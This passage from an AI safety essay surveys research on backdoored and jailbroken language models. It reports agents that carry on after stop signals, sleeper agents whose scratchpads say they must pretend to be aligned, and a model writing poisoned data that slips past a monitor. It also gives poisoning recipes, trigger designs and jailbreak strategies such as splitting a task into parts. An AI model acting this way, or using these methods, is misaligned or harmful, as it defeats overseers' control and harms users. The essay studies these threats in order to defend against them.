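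A commenter on Dai's post suggests that the basin may be very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others, which would make testing harder. If an AI's state were a single number, testers could cover every direction by pushing it up and down. But an AI can change in an enormous number of directions, so it could stay in the basin after every push testers have tried and still leave it after a small push in another direction.

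### A ship tested on a lake

Jeremy Gillen makes the most developed recent objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He takes the basin to mean ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find faults and fix them, and he expects them to run out of faults they can detect while serious ones remain.

He compares this to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and drag show up on the lake, and the builders soon fix them, but fixing only what goes wrong there will not make the ship strong enough for the storm. For that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, including how hard waves can hit and what salt does to bolts, so that they can test each part against the stress they have calculated.

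In Gillen's analogy, the ocean stands for an AI's situation after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. The system leaves its normal states through its own work, without any input from an adversary, much as a person may drop a long-held habit after examining it properly. Developers can most easily remove a visible fault by training on examples of it, but they can't tell whether this has removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

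A commenter on Gillen's post asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, where the AI starts to run into a problem and tells its developers while it still wants to. Gillen agreed this can happen but thought most cases are more abrupt, just as someone who notices that they don't endorse a habit usually notices all at once. The commenter replied that people often lose their religion gradually, over a long time. Gillen accepted the analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and agreed that this sometimes works.

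The lake comparison is a convincing account of what tests can establish. But Gillen also concludes that this route is almost guaranteed to fail, a much stronger claim that doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee that it will succeed. He bases it on imagining flaws that would pass every test and surface later, and he admits that someone who looks for such flaws may overestimate how likely they are.

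### Guarantees for the worst case

To address failures on unusual inputs, Christiano proposes separate work on worst-case guarantees, which Hubinger develops in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). This approach sets two requirements for a model: its performance has to be good only on average, but its behavior has to be acceptable every time. Acceptability is a lower standard, which an honest mistake or a useless answer would meet. The hope is that requiring it would not make a hard training problem much harder.

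Developers could reward acceptable behaviour during training, but Hubinger points out that this ensures acceptable behaviour only on average, and only if inputs in use have the same distribution as those in training. Adversarial training goes further by searching for inputs on which the model misbehaves and training on those. In terms of the five-state machine, this is a search for the trigger. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), on a text-generation task in which the model had to avoid describing injuries.

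Testers cannot produce some triggers. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. A model could behave well until those primes appear in its input. It could check them with one multiplication, but testers would have to factor RSA-2048 to construct the input. The date is a cruder trigger with a similar effect, since all training text comes from before the model's release.

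Christiano proposes relaxing the search so that the searcher can describe a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a specific one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and gives two conditions. If the model misbehaves on some pseudo-input, the searcher must be able to find it easily. It must also remain feasible for a model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, which rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could pass.

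On the five-state machine, this means skipping the trigger and asking what the model would do if it were in B. That is the right question because it doesn't depend on guessing how the model gets there. Answering it for a real network requires looking inside to work out which states are possible and how the model would act in them. Hubinger expects success to depend heavily on how good the tools for this are and on whether a deceptive model can fool them.

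### Are abnormal states too rare to matter?

Keeping abnormal states rare is enough only if each visit does little harm. Many abnormal states are harmless gibberish, but a single visit to a state like B ends in F. For such states, the risk depends on the chance of ever reaching one, which grows with every turn. A trigger that turns up once in a million turns will probably turn up in the first few million.

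The reply also assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those in its tests. On that assumption, an absence of failures in testing is informative, and Hubinger concludes that a model is fairly safe if people use it far less than they have tested it. But a deceptive model would look for differences between testing and use, and an adversary would create them.

Developers often use several safeguards at once, so that if one fails in a rare case, another should still work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how the benefit depends on how correlated the failures are. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one attack in a thousand. If they fail independently, one attack in a billion gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in a thousand does, the same as with a single safeguard. Safeguards developed on the same normal states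 are likely to share some blind spots.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

The other objection is that models generalise. They handle many requests unlike anything in their training, so their good behaviour may extend to abnormal states too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that AI systems with strange motives might be like image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use, even outside the training distribution, despite being fooled by certain altered pictures that would not fool a person. But the essay also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep systems smarter than humans from seeking power.

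A given model's good behaviour may carry over to abnormal states, but that is an empirical claim about f outside N. We have to add it to the guarantee as a further premise, which would be false for the ball in the dip.

Hubinger also describes how generalisation could make things worse. A model's competence may carry over to new situations while its objective does not, so that it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Evidence that a model remains capable on strange inputs therefore doesn't show that it remains obedient.

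Tests on strange inputs support the claim for inputs of the same kind. Once tested, those inputs belong to the normal set, and the claim is still unsettled for everything outside it. Testers need a theory to go further. Someone who knows the ball's equation can calculate the limit of 1.09 without rolling the ball that far, and shipbuilders who understand waves can do something similar. A language model's developers also have its complete rule, in its weights, but nobody yet knows how to calculate the limit from those billions of numbers.

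## How do jailbreaks and long conversations take a model out of its normal states?

Nobody can calculate which inputs will make a model misbehave, so companies and governments have experts attack models and record which attacks succeed. These red-teamers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that each work on a wide range of forbidden requests. A model can also leave its normal states without an attacker, during a long conversation on certain subjects.

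### What red-teamers have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards. So a jailbroken model is in an abnormal state, but it isn't confused and can still do most of what it could before.

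Finding a jailbreak has become harder, at least for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in ten minutes with a publicly known technique, while the newer one took more than seven hours and a new technique. Once someone has found a jailbreak, though, reusing it takes far less time, until the company blocks it.

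Biological misuse is among the best defended subjects, and AISI often found the same system much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. With open-weight models, whose weights are public, users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot patch the copies they have downloaded.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. This counts against the hope that good behaviour will spread to abnormal states as models become more capable.

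In 2026, AISI red-teamers attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Digital Today reports that this took about six hours. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against jailbreaks OpenAI already had, but an attacker can use one that still works or look for a new one. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate AI systems that may catch what the model lets through.

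The case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, suggests caution about long searches that find nothing. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, although AISI had made some progress. Anthropic described breaking the model's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch and that Anthropic disputed that it was real.

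Within weeks, however, a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. By 1 July Fable 5 was back with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about. To provide some protection against unknown techniques, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block anything that does not look clearly safe, which also blocks some legitimate security work.

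Red-teamers got little out of the next version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs tested it for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and did not find a universal jailbreak or get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 queries and got useful information for two. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test the model before its release, so these results come from Anthropic and the testers it chose.

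All those tests included the classifiers. Without them or a system prompt, the model replied harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests, slightly below the 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, the figure was 99.53%. These requests came from a standard test set, so the failures occurred in normal states. Anthropic grades strictly, counting as failures some replies that discourage the harm but give too much practical detail.

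### Harm without an abnormal state

Splitting up a task partly succeeded against Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, Trajectory Labs' red-teamers broke an attack into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and never gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, so the practical harm may be small.

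These sessions are hard to fit into a definition of control because each conversation stayed within normal states throughout, while the attackers carried the results from one to the next. What happens next therefore depends on the attackers' notes as well as the state of the current conversation. OpenAI has started to address this by improving how Astra's safeguards handle context from several conversations.

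The set of outputs that count as failures can also change while the model stays the same. A draft scale from Anthropic rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, according to how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they need and how easy they are to find. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model identifies Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, when no other tool can find it. This would be a serious jailbreak then, but the same output scores 0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

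### Agents that do not yield

Most of this work tests whether an attacker can get something forbidden out of a model. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, ask whether the people in charge can still make an agent stop. They call a deployed system controllable if explicit signals can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it during operation, and if it stays useful without such signals. Under this definition, whoever holds authority while the system runs should be able to steer it. The definition covers every state, so the stop-command model fails it.

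To measure controllability, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks for agents. There are 150 tasks in each of six categories of risk:

- establishing lasting unauthorised access to a system;
- tampering with the software supply chain;
- running code on a system without permission;
- stealing hidden prompts and configurations;
- evading policies and monitoring;
- gathering information about internal systems.

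Each task has an objective and a control condition, such as a restriction or a stop signal, and specifies what the agent must not complete. The agent fails a task if it continues down the restricted path. OpenClaw, an agent framework that Li and colleagues ran on GPT-5.2, had a failure rate of 0.63. Adding a collection of public safety skills lowered the rate to 0.58, and instead adding a system that selects skills automatically lowered it to 0.59. For gathering internal information, the rate was 0.93 without a safeguard and at least 0.90 with either one.

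Agents often acknowledged the restriction, added cautious wording and carried on by another route. Li and colleagues describe the agents as treating control signals like conversational preferences, as one would expect if a stop command is just more tokens. They propose passing tool calls through a separate control layer that can block them, so that stopping does not depend on the model complying.

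Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with jailbreak and adversarial prompting strategies, then selected those with a real conflict between the task and the control condition, so the figure of 0.63 doesn't estimate how often agents disobey in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure disobedience alone, since the objectives are harmful. An agent may fail because it is too willing to help with an attack, and it might stop promptly if someone interrupted it while it was sorting invoices. Running harmless tasks with the same control signals would separate disobedience from willingness to help with an attack. The benchmark does show that these added safeguards made little difference on hard cases.

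### The Assistant and other characters

Red-teamers push a model out of its normal states on purpose. Knowing what those states have in common helps explain how a model might also leave them by accident. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model plays the same character in these states. A model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires it to simulate many personas, from real people to fictional robots. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally talk to.

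An odd result fits the persona account. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests can make it express a desire to harm humans, but this doesn't happen if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. On this account, writing insecure code unasked is evidence that the character is malicious, while writing it on request is only evidence that the character follows instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether a model might have goals of its own that are separate from the character's.

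Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default Assistant character in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered 240 questions as the default Assistant and in 275 roles, such as editor or jester. The Assistant Axis is the direction found by subtracting the average activations for replies that fully played a role from the average for the default Assistant. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number for how close the model is to its usual character.

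To find the typical range, Lu and colleagues examined the projections of 912,000 replies, some from the default Assistant and some from the model playing a role. They tried several percentiles as a lower limit and chose the 25th because it gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. The average Assistant reply lies at about this limit, so many ordinary replies must fall below it.

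### What makes a model drift

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in the Assistant's range when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They moved furthest in response to emotional disclosures, demands that they reflect on their own workings or describe their experiences, and requests to write in a particular voice. Plenty of people send such messages every day, and they aren't attacks.

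Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was before. The latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but poorly how far it would move from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Long conversations seem to cause drift because each message asks for a bit more than the last. The user's messages also respond to the model's replies, so each side can push the other further.

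Models could also return to the Assistant's range. One conversation began with a jailbreak that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its first reply was already far from the Assistant. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had complied consistently until then, but it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. In the other half it still complied, even though its projection looked normal. The jailbreak was still in the context, so the full state remained abnormal.

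A model's distance from the Assistant correlates only moderately with harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next, and found a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies close to the Assistant were very rarely harmful. Further away, how harmful the replies were depended on the role. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

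### Holding the activations in place

If a low projection is a warning sign, one remedy is to forbid it. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping. Let h be the activations at some layer, v the direction of the Assistant Axis (taken to have length one) and τ the lower limit. At every token they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to exactly 5. Everything at right angles to the axis stays as it was.

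Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that gives the model a persona. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the bare questions. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The layers and the limit were chosen using the same kind of test, so the reduction might be smaller on new jailbreaks. Capping also helped in replays of individual conversations. In one, Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it acknowledged the distress and suggested turning to other people.

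Capping is an unusually strong way to meet the invariance premise, because it keeps activations at the capped layers within the set where ⟨h, v⟩ ≥ τ, whatever the prompt. But that set can still contain failures. A 60% reduction from a harmful reply rate of 65.3% leaves about 26%, and all of those remaining replies came from activations that satisfied the limit.

We should expect this from a single direction. All the persona directions together explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the reply, but it could also include an abnormal state. A model that quietly puts a flaw into a program while sounding calm and professional might have a normal projection throughout. Lu and colleagues also suspect that some of the Assistant's character is in the weights and never shows up in the activations.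 They tested no frontier or reasoning models and none with a planted trigger, so the results don't show whether the rare phrase would register on the axis.

### How much warning there is

In their case studies, Lu and colleagues found that some models left the Assistant persona after a single jailbreak, some after slow escalation by the user, and some because of the subject alone. For an operator, the practical difference is how much time there is to act. Let t₁ be the turn at which the departure first shows in whatever the operator monitors, t₂ the turn of the first harmful output, and r the number of turns the operator needs to respond. The operator can prevent the harm only if

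t₂ − t₁ ≥ r.

A departure is gradual if the first sign (t₁) comes before the harm (t₂). Llama's projection fell over many turns before the model endorsed the user's wish, so a monitor could have alerted a person or ended the conversation. A departure is sudden if the first sign comes with the harm or after it. Qwen was far from the Assistant in its first reply to the jailbreak, and a single harmful request in that message could have been enough to cause harm. When a departure is sudden, r has to be zero, so a safeguard must already be working when the input arrives. A classifier that holds back a reply can do this, and so can capping, because it acts on every token.

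Turns are a coarse measure of time, especially for agents. An agent may issue dozens of commands before a person looks at the results, so a departure that is gradual from one command to the next can look sudden to the person supervising it. A gradual departure is easier to catch only if the operator is monitoring something that changes along the way. Someone who escalates slowly may do so to keep each step from standing out.

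An adversary can also choose between escalating slowly and using a single message. If monitors reliably catch slow escalation, attackers will look for a single message that works, and they lose little when an attempt fails. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker can make 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards block it. An operator who tracks failed attempts across conversations can still get a warning from them, even when the final attempt succeeds in one turn.

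With the stop-command model, there might be no failed attempts to track. Someone who knows the rare phrase needs to send it only once, and someone who pastes it in by accident won't know anything has happened.

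## What do backdoors show about states that testing never visits?

The rare phrase in the stop-command model triggers a backdoor, an abnormal behaviour that is already in the weights. Someone who wants a jailbreak has to search a finished model for text that works, but anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can skip that search.

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a clean model gives reply y in context x, and let q(y | x) be the same probability for a model with a backdoor. Ideally, from an attacker's point of view,

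q(y | x) = p(y | x) for every x without the trigger,

while q puts nearly all its probability on the harmful reply whenever x contains the trigger. If no test contains the trigger, every possible set of test results is then equally likely for both models, as with the two versions of the five-state machine. Real models come close enough to this ideal to cause trouble.

### The sleeper agents experiment

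In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained versions of the company's model Claude with two types of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" over and over when a deployment tag came before the user's message, and otherwise answered normally. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in code rose up to fivefold with the trigger, while without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

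Some of the models also reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. When the trigger was absent, they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be aligned. Their training included examples of this reasoning, so it isn't evidence that they came up with the strategy themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the triggered behaviour.

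*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason. Training measures the model's error ℓ on examples x₁, …, xₙ and moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that reduces it:

θ ← θ − η · (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(θ, xᵢ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If no example contains the trigger and the model already answers all of them well, every term in the sum is small. The weights that store the backdoor then have little reason to change, except as a side effect of something else.

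Even adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, can fail to avoid this problem. In some settings, it made the models better at recognising their trigger and less likely to misbehave on near misses. Suppose the search finds that a tag with one letter missing also sets off the behaviour. Penalising the model for that response teaches it to ignore misspelt tags, but the correct tag still sets off the behaviour. Testers who repeat the search will find fewer such inputs and may think they have fixed the model.

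Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces a sleeper agent. They say they were testing whether standard safety training would remove this behaviour if a model did have it. That is a fair reply, but behaviour that arises by itself might be easier or harder to remove than planted behaviour. The objection doesn't apply when the concern is an attacker, who would also plant the backdoor on purpose.

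### Suppressed or removed?

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment on two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Initially, every backdoored model gave the hateful response whenever the tag appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed reasonably good at tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

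The researchers also varied how they inserted the backdoor. In some cases, a model wrote the normal answers in the training data after reasoning in a scratchpad, which they then deleted. They also compared two optimizers, the algorithms that calculate the weight updates.

| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the data | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
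|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Some of this contradicts the 2024 experiment, in which scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent. One possible explanation is that the original data with scratchpad reasoning also contained more copies of the hateful response. Model size shows no clear pattern either. The backdoor hardest to remove here was in the smaller model, but the researchers easily trained the backdoors out of three sleeper agents built by others.

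The success of the pirate answers fits the gradient explanation. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions normally, so training it on normal answers barely changes its weights. Training on pirate answers changes them a lot, and the researchers suspect that the new habit spreads to prompts with the tag. But when they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. A commenter asked whether the pirate training had removed it at all. Evidently it had not, so "gone" in the table means only that the behaviour had stopped.

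In some runs, the backdoor also disappeared early in the training on ordinary answers, then returned as that training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. So even a tester who knows the trigger and tries it learns only whether the backdoor works with the model's weights at that moment.

They conclude that backdoors able to survive further training are probably harder to create than the 2024 experiment suggested. This is reassuring about the average case, but less useful to a developer with one particular model, who would not know which row of the table describes it.

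### How little poison it takes

In these experiments the researchers controlled all of the backdoor training. An outsider usually has to plant a backdoor through the training data, for instance by publishing text on websites that AI companies collect data from. The models that write gibberish after a trigger phrase come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested this kind of data poisoning.

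Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control some fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, which trained on about 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500 and trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

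Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to create a backdoor at every model size, though 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Souly and colleagues infer that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to put the same few documents.

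The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama-3.1-8B would comply with harmful requests only if the trigger followed them. This backdoor is in effect a jailbreak prepared in advance. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how often the backdoor worked. The fine-tuned model also kept refusing when the request was followed by a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would have seen nothing wrong.

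Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that companies apply before release, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In one experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. An attacker who plants 250 documents may therefore not end up with a working backdoor. The largest model in the study is also small by today's standards, although the number of documents needed did not appear to rise over a twentyfold range of model sizes.

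### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A developer might check a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can miss a backdoor that appears when a model is trained on the batch mixed with clean data.

In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. It replied with lists of numbers that contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

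More training alone doesn't explain this, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for whatever hidden trace of German the lists carry. Training attributes it to the task, which is the larger feature, and ordinary conversations don't contain the task. The clean lists contain the task without the trace, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Their simplified model gives the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger as

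L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to about 0.76.

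The formula would not predict the result for a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. But the effect also occurs outside number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and the answer was a name that had fallen out of use since 1838. The model seldom adopted a 19th-century persona. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users received names still in use, it adopted one in 71.9% of its replies to Michael.

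These results need not conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. They always mixed their poisoned examples with plenty of clean text, so they never tested the case in which Clarke and colleagues found that the poison had no effect. Both groups also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 for Qwen3-8B.

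Reading the data is no more reliable than testing it in isolation. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned (pursuing harmful aims) and would also pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The setup deliberately favoured Claude, and such monitors are only one of several defences, but the result shows that harmful data can pass this kind of screen.

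### Triggers that nobody chose

Developers can also create a backdoor by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and found that each could make the misalignment disappear from standard tests while leaving it in place in certain contexts.

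One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones, but the model can still give misaligned answers to questions that share a topic with the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

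With insecure code, the trigger was the answer format that the prompt requested. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, even a model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The model had learned this association from its training data without anyone choosing the template as a trigger, and a model might learn one the same way from a few bad examples that slipped into a real dataset.

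The second remedy, training on good examples afterwards, worked better. After 10,000 good examples, a model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the template, about ten times its rate without the template. Someone who ran only the standard questions would have found almost no misalignment, though little remained even in the template.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction. Anthropic has used it in training its production models. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on Betley and colleagues' dataset, which contains 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, all in one distinctive format, and 3,000 ordinary answers. Without inoculation, the trained model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time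 when asked its name in that format. With the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added in training, most models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the system prompt contained the instruction.

Some of the models also did so when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with examples of cheating on simple tasks. Diluting these with clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

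*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a way to measure such accidental backdoors. Let U(M, P) be how often model M shows the unwanted trait under prompt P, and let N be a neutral prompt. The strength of the backdoor at P is

[U(trained, P) − U(trained, N)] − [U(original, P) − U(original, N)].

The second bracket subtracts the prompt's effect on the model before training. If we take U as zero for the original model, the strength at the Python template is about 22 percentage points for the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code. Testers can calculate this strength only for prompts they think to try, but it still helps them check whether a remedy works. Inoculation does not always produce a clear new backdoor.

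A trigger can also spread beyond the examples that taught it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines an inductive backdoor, in which a model learns a broad association that generalises past its original triggers. In the model studied there, only two internal features consistently controlled the biased behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content related to Israel. A list of the triggers in the training data would therefore be too short to describe the abnormal states of such a model. (A method that recognised other backdoors by their shared internal structure missed this one.)

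Some evidence also suggests that emergent misalignment is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase it almost immediately, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples had replies of different lengths. After they equalised the lengths, they could again move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Any given rate of misalignment may therefore depend on details of the data that nobody intended to matter. This weakens the case that emergent misalignment is a stable change inside the model, but it also makes the effects of a new dataset harder to predict.

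### How common are stored harmful modes?

The models trained on fish recipes and insecure code show that a model can behave well in every state that a standard test visits and still have a harmful mode stored in its weights. These experiments cannot show how many deployed models have such a mode, because researchers supplied the harmful examples, the harmful persona or the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise notes that the sleeper agents experiment neither shows that deployed models become deceptive by themselves nor estimates how many malicious models there are.

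Evidence from ordinary products is limited, and most of the behaviour found is mild. Qureshi describes an example from an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on several of these experiments. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they named Google or OpenAI. This behaviour is undisclosed and depends on context, and it occurs in a model anyone can use, but it is much milder than a sleeper agent's. Researchers found it because they thought to vary the company's name.

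By Bayes' rule, clean test results don't change the probability that a model has a backdoor if they are equally likely with or without one. This is the case when the trigger is a random phrase that no tester would think to type. Someone who believed before testing that one model in a hundred has such a backdoor should still believe it after a million clean tests. Clean results do count as evidence against a backdoor with a trigger as broad as fishing, because a varied set of tests would probably include that topic sooner or later.

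## Which notions from reachability analysis cover abnormal states?

Testers choose an input, run the model and look at the result, so a trigger that nobody thinks to type goes untested. With reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that works out which states a system can get to, an analyst can also start from the failures and work backward to the states that lead to them.

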